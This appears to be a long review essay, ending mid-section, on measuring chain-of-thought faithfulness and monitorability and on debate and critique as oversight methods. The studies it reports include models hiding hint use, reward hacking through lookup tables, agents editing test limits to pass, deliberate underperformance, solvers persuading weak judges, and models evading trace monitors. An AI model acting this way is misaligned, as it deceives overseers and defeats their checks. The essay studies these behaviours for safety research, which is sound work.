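Testing a measure of faithfulness requires reasoning traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful. One way to get them is to use a task whose output reveals the intermediate computation.

In a Collatz sequence, for instance, an even number is followed by half its value, and an odd number by three times its value plus one. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A model that gets the later terms right has almost certainly worked through the earlier ones, so researchers can check its trace against its output.

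*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) uses BonaFide, a collection of reasoning traces built so that each is known to be faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues report that measures that edit the trace did worse than guessing on BonaFide, with AUROCs below 0.5. These measures tended to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones.

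The part of BonaFide that uses misleading hints covers obscure facts, very hard exam questions and medical diagnoses, according to *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). Each hint points to a wrong answer, and only traces that end in that answer count. A model would seldom reach a particular wrong answer to an obscure question without the hint, so the hint probably caused most of these answers. The label then depends on whether the trace mentions using the hint, so Zaman and Srivastava's objection still applies to this part, though not to tasks like the Collatz sequence.

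BonaFide uses cases constructed so that the ground truth is known, so the measures' failure on them doesn't prove that they fail on agents. An agent may need to reason in writing to complete a hard task, and truncating the reasoning trace should work better as a test when the model needs that trace. Still, it would be odd to trust a measure on a long trajectory where the ground truth is unknown after it has failed on tasks where the ground truth is known.

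### What experts can see

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, used expert judgement as a substitute for ground truth. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces by four models on logic, mathematics, common misconceptions and biology. The experts couldn't see inside the models, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, of which the most common were skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, but they had already discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle.

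Language-model judges did best overall among the 11 detectors that Shen and colleagues compared. This is unsurprising, since the judges read the same text as the experts and could look for the same signs. The result shows that a model can imitate the experts' reading, but not whether the experts were right about the computation.

The best judge's F1 scores were between 68 and 79 for traces by Llama 3.1 8B but between 42 and 55 for traces by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful traces. But part of the drop is probably because fewer of Gemini's traces were unfaithful, since F1 tends to fall when the cases to be detected are rare. On the mathematics questions, random guessing scored 37 for Llama and only 14 for Gemini.

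Angdembay and colleagues then split the same traces by whether the final answer was right. The table shows AUROC on the 633 traces for which they had every measure.

| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Language-model judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Knowing that the answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |

Whether the answer was wrong predicted the experts' label better than any measure except the judge. Among wrong answers, no formula-based measure did detectably better than chance, and the judge also became less accurate. An overseer who uses such a measure may mostly be identifying wrong answers, and in open-ended work nobody knows which answers are wrong.

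The step-removal score did worse than guessing because it tended to rate unfaithful traces above faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that the score may rise with a model's dependence on the written steps. If someone deletes a step, a model that can solve the pen problem will work out 101 again, so its trace gets a low score. A model that wrote its steps to justify an answer it couldn't have found alone goes wrong when a step is missing, so its trace gets a high score.

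The split itself calls for caution. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have known which answers were wrong and let that affect their labels. The size of the split also depends on the version of the data. In the release Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in wrong answers, compared with 52% (204 of 389) based on the counts in Shen and colleagues' paper.

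Angdembay and colleagues also tested whether artificial examples can stand in for the expert labels. For one set of examples, they gave models an answer and told them to justify it. Simple classifiers could recognise these traces from the activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it reads) in all seven models tested. But the same classifiers did no better than chance on the expert labels in the two models where that comparison was possible. Classifiers trained on hinted traces did carry over to the expert labels in one model, with an average AUROC of 0.62 on its wrong answers. As with planted faults in agent runs, the examples that were easiest to produce and detect were the least useful for training a detector to find natural cases.

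### Reading the activations

If the visible text is a poor guide to faithfulness, a detector could use a model's internal activations instead. VERITAS, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, runs a finished trace through a small model and records its activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. It translates these activations into words the model is likely to produce, then measures how strongly words associated with faithful traces appear at different depths of the model and stages of the trace. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the trace as faithful or unfaithful.

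The table shows AUROC when the small model is Qwen3-4B. Information gain and answer tracing are older measures based on the probabilities a model gives to words.

| Detector | BonaFide hints | Mathematics | Logic | Misconceptions | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering (truncation) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Information gain | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Answer tracing | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
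| Simple classifier on last-word activations | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| VERITAS | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

VERITAS has the best score in every column, but the other methods' results are more informative about transfer. Information gain is one of the better methods on hints but close to guessing on three of the four expert-labelled subjects. Truncation has nearly the opposite pattern. Someone who had validated either method on one kind of trace would have badly misjudged how well it works on another.

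VERITAS transfers fairly well between the four expert-labelled subjects. A classifier trained on one subject keeps 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful traces and on unfaithful traces) when tested on another. These percentages overstate how well it transfers, because guessing already gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. If balanced accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.64, for example, the classifier keeps 89% of it but only about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

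A more basic problem with calling this a view of the computation behind the answer is that the small models mostly processed traces that other models had written. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the expert-labelled traces, so its activations show how it processes a trace, not how GPT-4o-mini or Gemini produced it. VERITAS may still be a good detector by picking up patterns in the text, but it would then miss any influence that left no mark on the text.

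On the BonaFide hints, the label depends on what the trace discloses, so a detector can succeed by recognising an admission. VERITAS's large lead over the language-model judges also doesn't show that it would beat a strong judge, because the judges tested were small and had a balanced accuracy of only 0.58 and 0.43 on these traces.

### The few tests on agents

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) observes that most studies of faithful reasoning cover language models answering questions, not agents. Few studies cover agents, and most of those test a single decision.

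The largest study is *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 15 open models for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included a cue about the user's preferences. They put the cue, with identical wording, in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. The cue either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the model had stated in its reasoning trace that it had decided to tailor the answer.

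All 15 models disclosed the cue less often when it came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also disclosed the cue less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of them, though for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because it disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

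This matters for agents because they learn mostly through tools, and a test that puts the hint in the user's message would make their reasoning look more faithful than it is. But here too, some answers may match the cue by coincidence. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it half the time. In each condition, the overall match rate was between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but a single uncued answer can't rule out coincidence. If cues from tools had less influence, more of the matches would be coincidental, and even faithful reasoning would mention the cue less often.

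The models weren't really acting as agents, either. The researchers wrote the tool call in advance, and each model only continued from its result.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a corruption test on 400 choices between two actions in the household game ALFWorld. When the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, the original model followed it 81.75% of the time. After training to compare good and bad actions, the model followed it only 28.25% of the time. By the corruption test's standard, the original model is more faithful because its choices depend more on the written reasoning, but most people would prefer the trained model. The trained model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% when it had to choose without reasoning, so its own reasoning still helped a little.

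*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back, shows how the format of a trace can mislead this kind of test. Without its reasoning, the model almost always intervened, which looks like strong dependence on the reasoning. But replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards the originals, so the content did matter, though much less than removing the reasoning had suggested.

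Other experiments give conflicting results on how much an agent's written reasoning affects its actions. In a simple grid world, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that edits to the reasoning strongly redirected the agent's preferred actions. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Early prediction alone proves little, since many such decisions are easy to foresee. More worryingly, when the researchers altered the activations to reverse the decision, they succeeded in between 7% and 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often rationalised the new choice. Such reasoning would give a reader a false account of why the agent acted, though nobody alters an agent's activations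 this way outside the laboratory.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) mentions agents in its title, but its questions were about general knowledge, science and mathematics, and it describes no tool use. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step in 30 reasoning traces and reports that the answer stayed nearly the same in 23 of them. He concludes that agents' reasoning is often theatre. He also notes that the model often spotted the contradiction and went back to its original view. If the model does this openly in the text, the trace accurately reports what happened.

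None of these experiments tests whether an agent's trace explains what it did during a long task with real tools. A truncation test on such work would also have the same problem that resampling had with the bug fix. The agent can recover a deleted thought from tool output still in the record, and the test would then count the thought as irrelevant even if the agent had relied on it.

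## Does readable reasoning on short questions predict readable reasoning in agent work?

A reasoning trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. The reader is usually another language model, called a monitor.

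Most tests of monitorability use short questions, often multiple choice. A model's scores in several subjects tend to rise and fall together on these tests, but the tests share a format that agent work lacks. What a model writes down also seems to depend less on the subject than on how much reasoning the behaviour requires.

### Scoring a monitor

The usual score multiplies the true positive rate, which is the share of real cases the monitor flags, by the true negative rate, which is the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. Suppose an agent cheats in 50 of 200 runs. The monitor flags 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 15 of the other 150, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags every run or none scores 0. Random guessing scores at most 0.25 on average, when it flags half the runs.

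Unlike AUROC, this score depends on how suspicious a run has to look before the monitor flags it. Neither measure accounts for how rare cheating is. If only 10 runs in 10,000 involved cheating, the same monitor would catch eight of them and raise 999 false alarms.

The score also depends on which monitor reads the traces. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, treat monitorability as a property of the model that produced the traces. They tested this by scoring the same traces with two monitors. The two monitors' scores correlated at 0.98 on medical questions but only 0.62 on code questions.

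### Where the labels come from

To calculate either rate, researchers need to know what the model actually did. One way to find out is to change the prompt, usually by adding a hint towards a wrong answer, and run the question many times with and without the change. As with the hint tests for faithfulness, nobody can tell whether the hint caused any single answer. The score gets around this by using the minimum share calculated earlier, $(q-p)/q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the rates of the hinted answer without and with the hint. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of the hinted answers, then

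$$\text{TPR}=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{f}{(q-p)/q}\Big)$$

In the earlier example, where the rate rose from 30% to 60%, that minimum was one half. A monitor that flags 40% of the hinted answers scores 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One that flags half of them scores 1, even if it flags the wrong half.

Weak hints make the test too easy. If a hint raises the rate of hinted answers only from 30% to 31%, flagging one hinted answer in 31 is enough for a perfect score. Researchers therefore drop questions on which the hint had little effect, which can leave very few. In one rerun with three small DeepSeek models, only 3% to 5% of MATH questions passed the filter, as did 16% to 17% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The questions that pass differ by model, so two models' scores are often based on different questions.

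Chance can also distort the filter. Guan and colleagues tested whether a model deliberately underperforms when told that showing its knowledge would get it deleted. Late in training, the model had mostly stopped underperforming and the remaining "effects" were noise, so the score appeared to drop, as if the model had begun to hide its reasons. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to choose the questions and the rest to calculate the score.

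Labels can also come from a problem with few known solution routes. With the Collatz sequences described earlier, for example, the monitor has to find the intermediate terms in the trace. This gives only a true positive rate, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model tried the route and made a mistake. If the model finds a valid route that nobody listed, the test counts an accurate trace as a failure. Such labels are hard to get for agent work, because nobody could list every acceptable route even for the small bug fix described earlier.

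The remaining source of labels is a conclusive outcome, such as whether an agent completed a secret side task that researchers gave it. This source suits agents best because the label depends on what the agent did, regardless of how it reasoned. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that monitors more often caught GPT-5 doing side tasks during multi-step software tasks when they could read its reasoning.

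An agent's monitor can usually see its actions as well as its reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore defines monitorability by what an overseer can tell from actions, outputs and any other available evidence. An agent with an uninformative reasoning trace may still be easy to catch if its misbehaviour is obvious in the log.

### Scores that rise and fall together

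Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, with 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science or following precise instructions. They rewarded the models only for correct answers and format. Throughout training, they used hints to measure monitorability in mathematics, code, science and a general group that included medicine and logic grids.

Scores on science, code and general questions correlated strongly across the saved versions of each model. Mathematics scores correlated less strongly with the others. A strong correlation means that training which raises the score in one subject tends to raise it in another, but the two scores can still differ.

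The science, code and general questions were also similar to each other. All were multiple choice and used the same three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, leaked grading code and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Two of the three mathematics sets asked for a free answer and used different hints, which Xiong and colleagues consider a likely reason for the lower correlations. If changing the answer format and hints weakens the relationship this much, a score on short questions is a doubtful guide to agent work, which differs from them far more.

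The code result doesn't narrow that gap much. The model had to choose the right completion of a program from a list in each of 164 questions. The models wrote programs in other tests, but the researchers used those tests only to measure ability. They didn't test whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning while it writes code, runs it and responds to the errors.

The table shows the change in score for each kind of training, averaged over both models and over science, code and some of the general questions. The early column gives the largest gain in the first 300 steps, and the late column gives the change from that peak to step 800.

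| Training data | Early gain | Late change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat overstated, since the best of several noisy measurements will usually beat the starting point by chance. The averages also hide some losses. Training the larger model on science slightly lowered its science score and lowered its scores on code and on the underperformance test by much more. Ability at the tasks and monitorability were only weakly related and sometimes moved in opposite directions.

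A higher score may not mean that the reasoning has become a better guide to the answer. As scores rose, the models attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall. The hint is in the prompt, so a model could mention it more often without relying more on its written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

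Another measure was whether changing the conclusion of a trace also changed the answer. This mostly agreed with the hint score for the larger model, but agreed less consistently for the smaller one outside mathematics. Agents add a complication because much of what influences them arrives through tools, and the models that Gema and colleagues tested were less open about cues from tools.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

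A more general reason to expect readable traces in difficult work comes from how models are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each word through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only the results of earlier ones, so a model can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes something. To take more, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the trace at some point.

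This is a good argument that some information has to be in the written reasoning, but the model could in principle write it in a form that no monitor understands. The argument also applies to the reasoning behind the misbehaviour, which may be much shorter than the reasoning for the task. An agent might need hundreds of written steps to build a program and almost none to decide to fake a test result.

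In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a small model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to write programs while seeing some of the tests. It often passed those tests by copying the expected outputs from the prompt into a lookup table, which takes very little reasoning. The programs then failed hidden tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning trace often contained only generic remarks about debugging and didn't mention the table.

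In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested the argument on 11 models from six families, replicating an earlier study of Google's Gemini models. They used 60 GPQA questions that the model being tested could already answer at least half the time. Simple hints stated a wrong answer outright, while complex hints required the model to work something out. For example, one complex hint was (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0, which gives (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C.

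All 11 models followed simple hints without disclosing them, and did so more often than they chose the same answer by chance. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out the calculation.

That fits the argument, but the models followed complex hints so rarely that they had few chances to hide anything. They may have been unable to decode the hints, or may not have tried. The judge also applied different standards to the two kinds of hint, requiring the trace to attribute the answer to a simple hint but only to show the decoding of a complex one.

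### Do harder tasks make reasoning easier or harder to read?

Xiong and colleagues found that their models scored lower on large logic grids than on small ones, and lower on GPQA than on easier science questions. This looks like the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty forces a model to write its reasoning down.

The two studies made different things harder, though. Dhoot and Hao kept to questions the model could answer and made the hint harder to use, while Xiong and colleagues made the question harder but still stated the answer in the hint. A model stuck on a large logic grid has more reason to take the hint, and it can do so without working anything out in writing. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest that a model facing a problem beyond its ability may use the hint without saying so clearly.

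So the results probably don't conflict. The argument from necessity concerns the difficulty of the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, and a hard task can make a model more likely to take an easy shortcut. Varying the difficulty of the question and of the hint separately, using the same models, would test this explanation directly.

For agents, the rule that "hard tasks are safe to monitor" is too simple. A long plan to sabotage a project while keeping every test passing would probably leave evidence in the reasoning trace, but skipping a tedious check might not, even in a project that takes days.

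Models also differ in how much reasoning they need to write down. In a second experiment, Dhoot and Hao used five kinds of complex hint and measured how much better each model decoded them with a reasoning trace than without one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do multi-digit multiplication without a reasoning trace, while most of the other models could not. Almost none of the models needed a trace for simple deductive puzzles, but OLMo 3 32B and gpt-oss-120b did.

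Models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. Among answers that followed a hint, the share that hid its use was at most 30% for every combination of model and hint, and it had little relation to whether the model needed the trace. This is reassuring about these models, but it weakens the case that they write out their reasoning because they need to. If they do so mainly by default, further training could change that.

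Training can also make reasoning traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitoring of three models whose traces earlier training had made less useful.

Models are becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model's success rate without written reasoning falls to 50%. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes. For GPT-6 Astra it is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour.

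The Astra figure is rough because the model got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all. Without those, the best fit for the short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours. The individual results are easier to interpret. On a test that requires following a chain of up to ten lookups, GPT-5.5 got 63% right without a reasoning trace and Astra got 100%.

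Researchers at OpenAI expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text better can also reason better without writing their reasoning down. They conclude that scaling towards more intelligent systems will make traces harder to monitor, though they call their measures imperfect proxies. OpenAI also reports that Astra models could evade its trace monitors when told to. Evidence from agents also suggests that monitoring is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used pre-release tests to track the properties that make frontier models monitorable, and report that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

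### Coding tasks that weren't impossible

Evaluations with a decisive outcome should give the best evidence about agents, but even an automated check of the outcome can produce wrong labels. Guan and colleagues released a suite that includes coding tasks whose tests are supposed to be impossible to pass honestly, because they require a program faster or shorter than any real solution could be. An agent that passes all the tests must therefore have cheated, for instance by editing them, and the monitor should flag the run.

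The limit for each task is the length or running time of a reference solution divided by some factor. This assumes that the reference solution is close to the best possible, but people often write code to be readable rather than short or fast. In one task, the reference solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a working solution in 93 characters.

Researchers who rebuilt the tasks found this example by running DeepSeek five times on each task, in a standard version and in a version that explicitly forbade cheating. All the tests passed in 72 of the 750 runs.

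| Limit | Version | Runs | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Standard | 250 | 24 |
| Length | Cheating forbidden | 250 | 10 |
| Running time | Standard | 125 | 24 |
| Running time | Cheating forbidden | 125 | 14 |

One of the researchers then read the 72 runs and found that all 14 in the last row were genuine solutions wrongly labeled "cheating."

Making the limits stricter causes a different problem. One task had a reference solution of 456 characters and a limit of 20. DeepSeek decided that the limit had to be a mistake, raised it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a normal solution. The researchers lean towards calling this cheating, but they found some of the model's arguments fairly convincing. A user would probably want the agent to explain that the limit is impossible and ask how to proceed, but the setup didn't allow that.

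The score depends heavily on how one labels such runs. On the length tasks, it was about 17 percentage points higher when only runs that cheated without a good reason counted as cheating than when every run that passed the tests did. Suppose, for example, that 24 runs pass, six of them honestly, and the monitor flags 12 of the 18 that cheated. Its true positive rate is 12/18, or 67%. If all 24 count as cheating, the rate falls to 12/24, or 50%, because the six honest runs that the monitor correctly cleared now count as misses.

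A shift of 17 points is as large as the biggest average gain that Xiong and colleagues reported for the first 300 steps of training. It is also based on only 24 passing runs in one version of the length tasks and 10 in the other, and on one person's reading of them. On the standard running-time tasks, the choice of definition made no difference because the monitor flagged none of the passing runs and so scored zero.

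### When reading the trace isn't enough

A monitor can also fail when the labels are sound. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* (2026) notes that current models have saturated existing monitoring benchmarks, often just by reading the trace. It introduces five harder tasks, including spotting sycophancy and unusual answers.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected nine tasks of this kind. In one, the monitor reads part of a reasoning trace by Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (short pieces of text). Qwen3-32B may check the same answer a dozen times before it stops. The researchers labeled each point by sampling 50 continuations from it, and kept only points where at least 45 agreed, so that no label depended on a single chance continuation.

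Half of the points led to an early stop, but GPT-5.2 said "yes" almost every time. When given examples and asked for a yes or no, it always answered yes, so its true negative rate and its score were both zero. Simple classifiers that read Qwen's internal activations reached an AUROC above 0.90, even when they were trained on data without mathematics and tested on mathematics puzzles. Enough information was available to make the prediction, but GPT-5.2 didn't extract it from the text.

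Another task comes closer to predicting a harmful action. A user repeatedly tells Gemma 3 27B that its answer is wrong, and Gemma can use a command that supposedly deletes the model. The monitor has to predict whether Gemma will use the command in its next reply. Here too, classifiers trained for the task did much better than GPT-5.2. In six of the nine tasks, the best method that didn't use a language model as the reader beat the best method that did.

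In some of these comparisons, the better method only counted words, so its advantage can't have come from access to the model's internals. It was trained on many labelled examples to recognise phrases that tend to come before the behaviour, while GPT-5.2 was given a description of the task and at most a handful of examples. Someone overseeing an agent that does the same kind of task thousands of times might be able to collect such training examples, but there would be none for a one-off research project.

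Ivanova and colleagues chose these tasks because GPT-5.2 struggled with them, so its failures don't show how often reading a trace fails in general. They also tried only a few prompts, and a better prompt or a stronger monitor might do well. Most of the tasks concern what a model will do next or how varied its answers are, not whether it has misbehaved during a long piece of work.

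## Do debate, critique and prover–verifier training carry over from checkable problems?

When a judge, either a person or a weaker model, can't evaluate a model's work alone, another model may be able to help. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. In critique, a model points out flaws in the work and the judge decides whether they are real. In prover–verifier training, a model earns rewards for solutions that a weaker model can check, in the hope that people will also find them easier to check.

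In the invented bug fix, one debater might argue that the repaired sales report is correct, and the other that it still omits orders. A critic might point out that nobody has specified which time zone determines when the month ends. This helps only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one. Researchers can measure that only when they know the right answer, so most experiments have used questions with known answers.

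### Debate when the judge can see everything

The original 2018 proposal for debate rested on the hope that telling the truth would be each debater's best strategy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions, including toy deductions from PrOntoQA, model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, science exams and reading comprehension. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds. For comparison, judges also answered alone, or after questioning a single "consultant" that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

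Debate beat consultancy on every set, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Debate looks less effective when compared with judges who answered alone. On the reading tasks, where only the debaters could see the article, all but the weakest judge did better with debate, though they did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the text questions where judges had the same information as the debaters, including the toy deductions, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself.

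Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters finding the relevant passage. That could still be useful for agent work, since an overseer who can't read a log of 600,000 tokens is much like a judge without the article. A program could check that a debater's quotations appear in the log, as one did for the articles. But this would help only with errors that a short quotation can reveal.

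*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports mostly negative results from a 2024 experiment in which models debated code in front of people who couldn't program.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results on contest programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. In this version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's score compared with hearing only the proposer. The score averages the judge's F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on wrong ones. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the work themselves.

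| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so we can't tell from these results which one matters more.

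Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement. A single critique may therefore work as well as a debate when the only aim is a verdict on finished work. Elasky and colleagues recommend first checking that the critic outperforms the judge on the kind of work being judged, which is sensible but requires labelled cases.

### Human judges

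People may use debates differently than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of people who heard a single consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

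The debate group started lower, however, so the final scores matter too. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. If those were the sizes, the difference of about nine points in final accuracy has a standard error of nearly eight points, so it could easily be due to chance. In a separate test, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

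Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. The human result is encouraging for questions that non-experts can't check with a program. But each debater wrote at most 100 words per turn about one factual claim, which is much easier to judge than a project with hundreds of decisions.

### Training models to win debates

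Debate is also meant for training, and an initially accurate judge may become less accurate as models train to persuade it. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

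Without a critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. For open-ended work, this stability matters more than the higher peak because developers can't measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

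This worked only with a limit on critique length. Without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers could recognise this as a failure because they knew many of the solutions were right. In open-ended work, a critic that always wins might be fooling the judge, or most of the work might be bad. Kenton and colleagues also report that a similar experiment by another group improved accuracy while its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

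They name coding-agent trajectories and open-ended research among the tasks that most need debate, but their experiments cover only mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for production agents. "Primarily theoretical" seems a little harsh given these experiments, but none of them tested debate on an agent's trajectory.

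### A critic trained on inserted bugs

Critique was applied to realistic work earlier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code ChatGPT had written for users. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as a code reviewer would. They also asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques they would rank highly.

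CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs.

The critic's skill therefore carried over to natural bugs, but with a smaller advantage. Part of the drop is probably because a person had already noticed every natural bug, which made these bugs easier for human reviewers to catch. Training also contributed, because CriticGPT learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

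CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone and wrote more complete critiques than people working without help.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic found a problem and a person reviewed it, the person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests that the critic is useful beyond code, but the comparison is biased in the critic's favor because the 24% covers only answers in which it had found a problem. A persuasive critique may also have lowered some ratings.

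The critic didn't significantly help people choose between a passing and a failing solution to hard contest problems. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find these pairs, and a single critique couldn't identify the bugs. Elasky and colleagues' later success on contest code suggests that the obstacle was the critic's ability rather than the type of task. But the 2024 study used mostly short code and didn't test projects with several files.

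### Solutions written for a weaker checker

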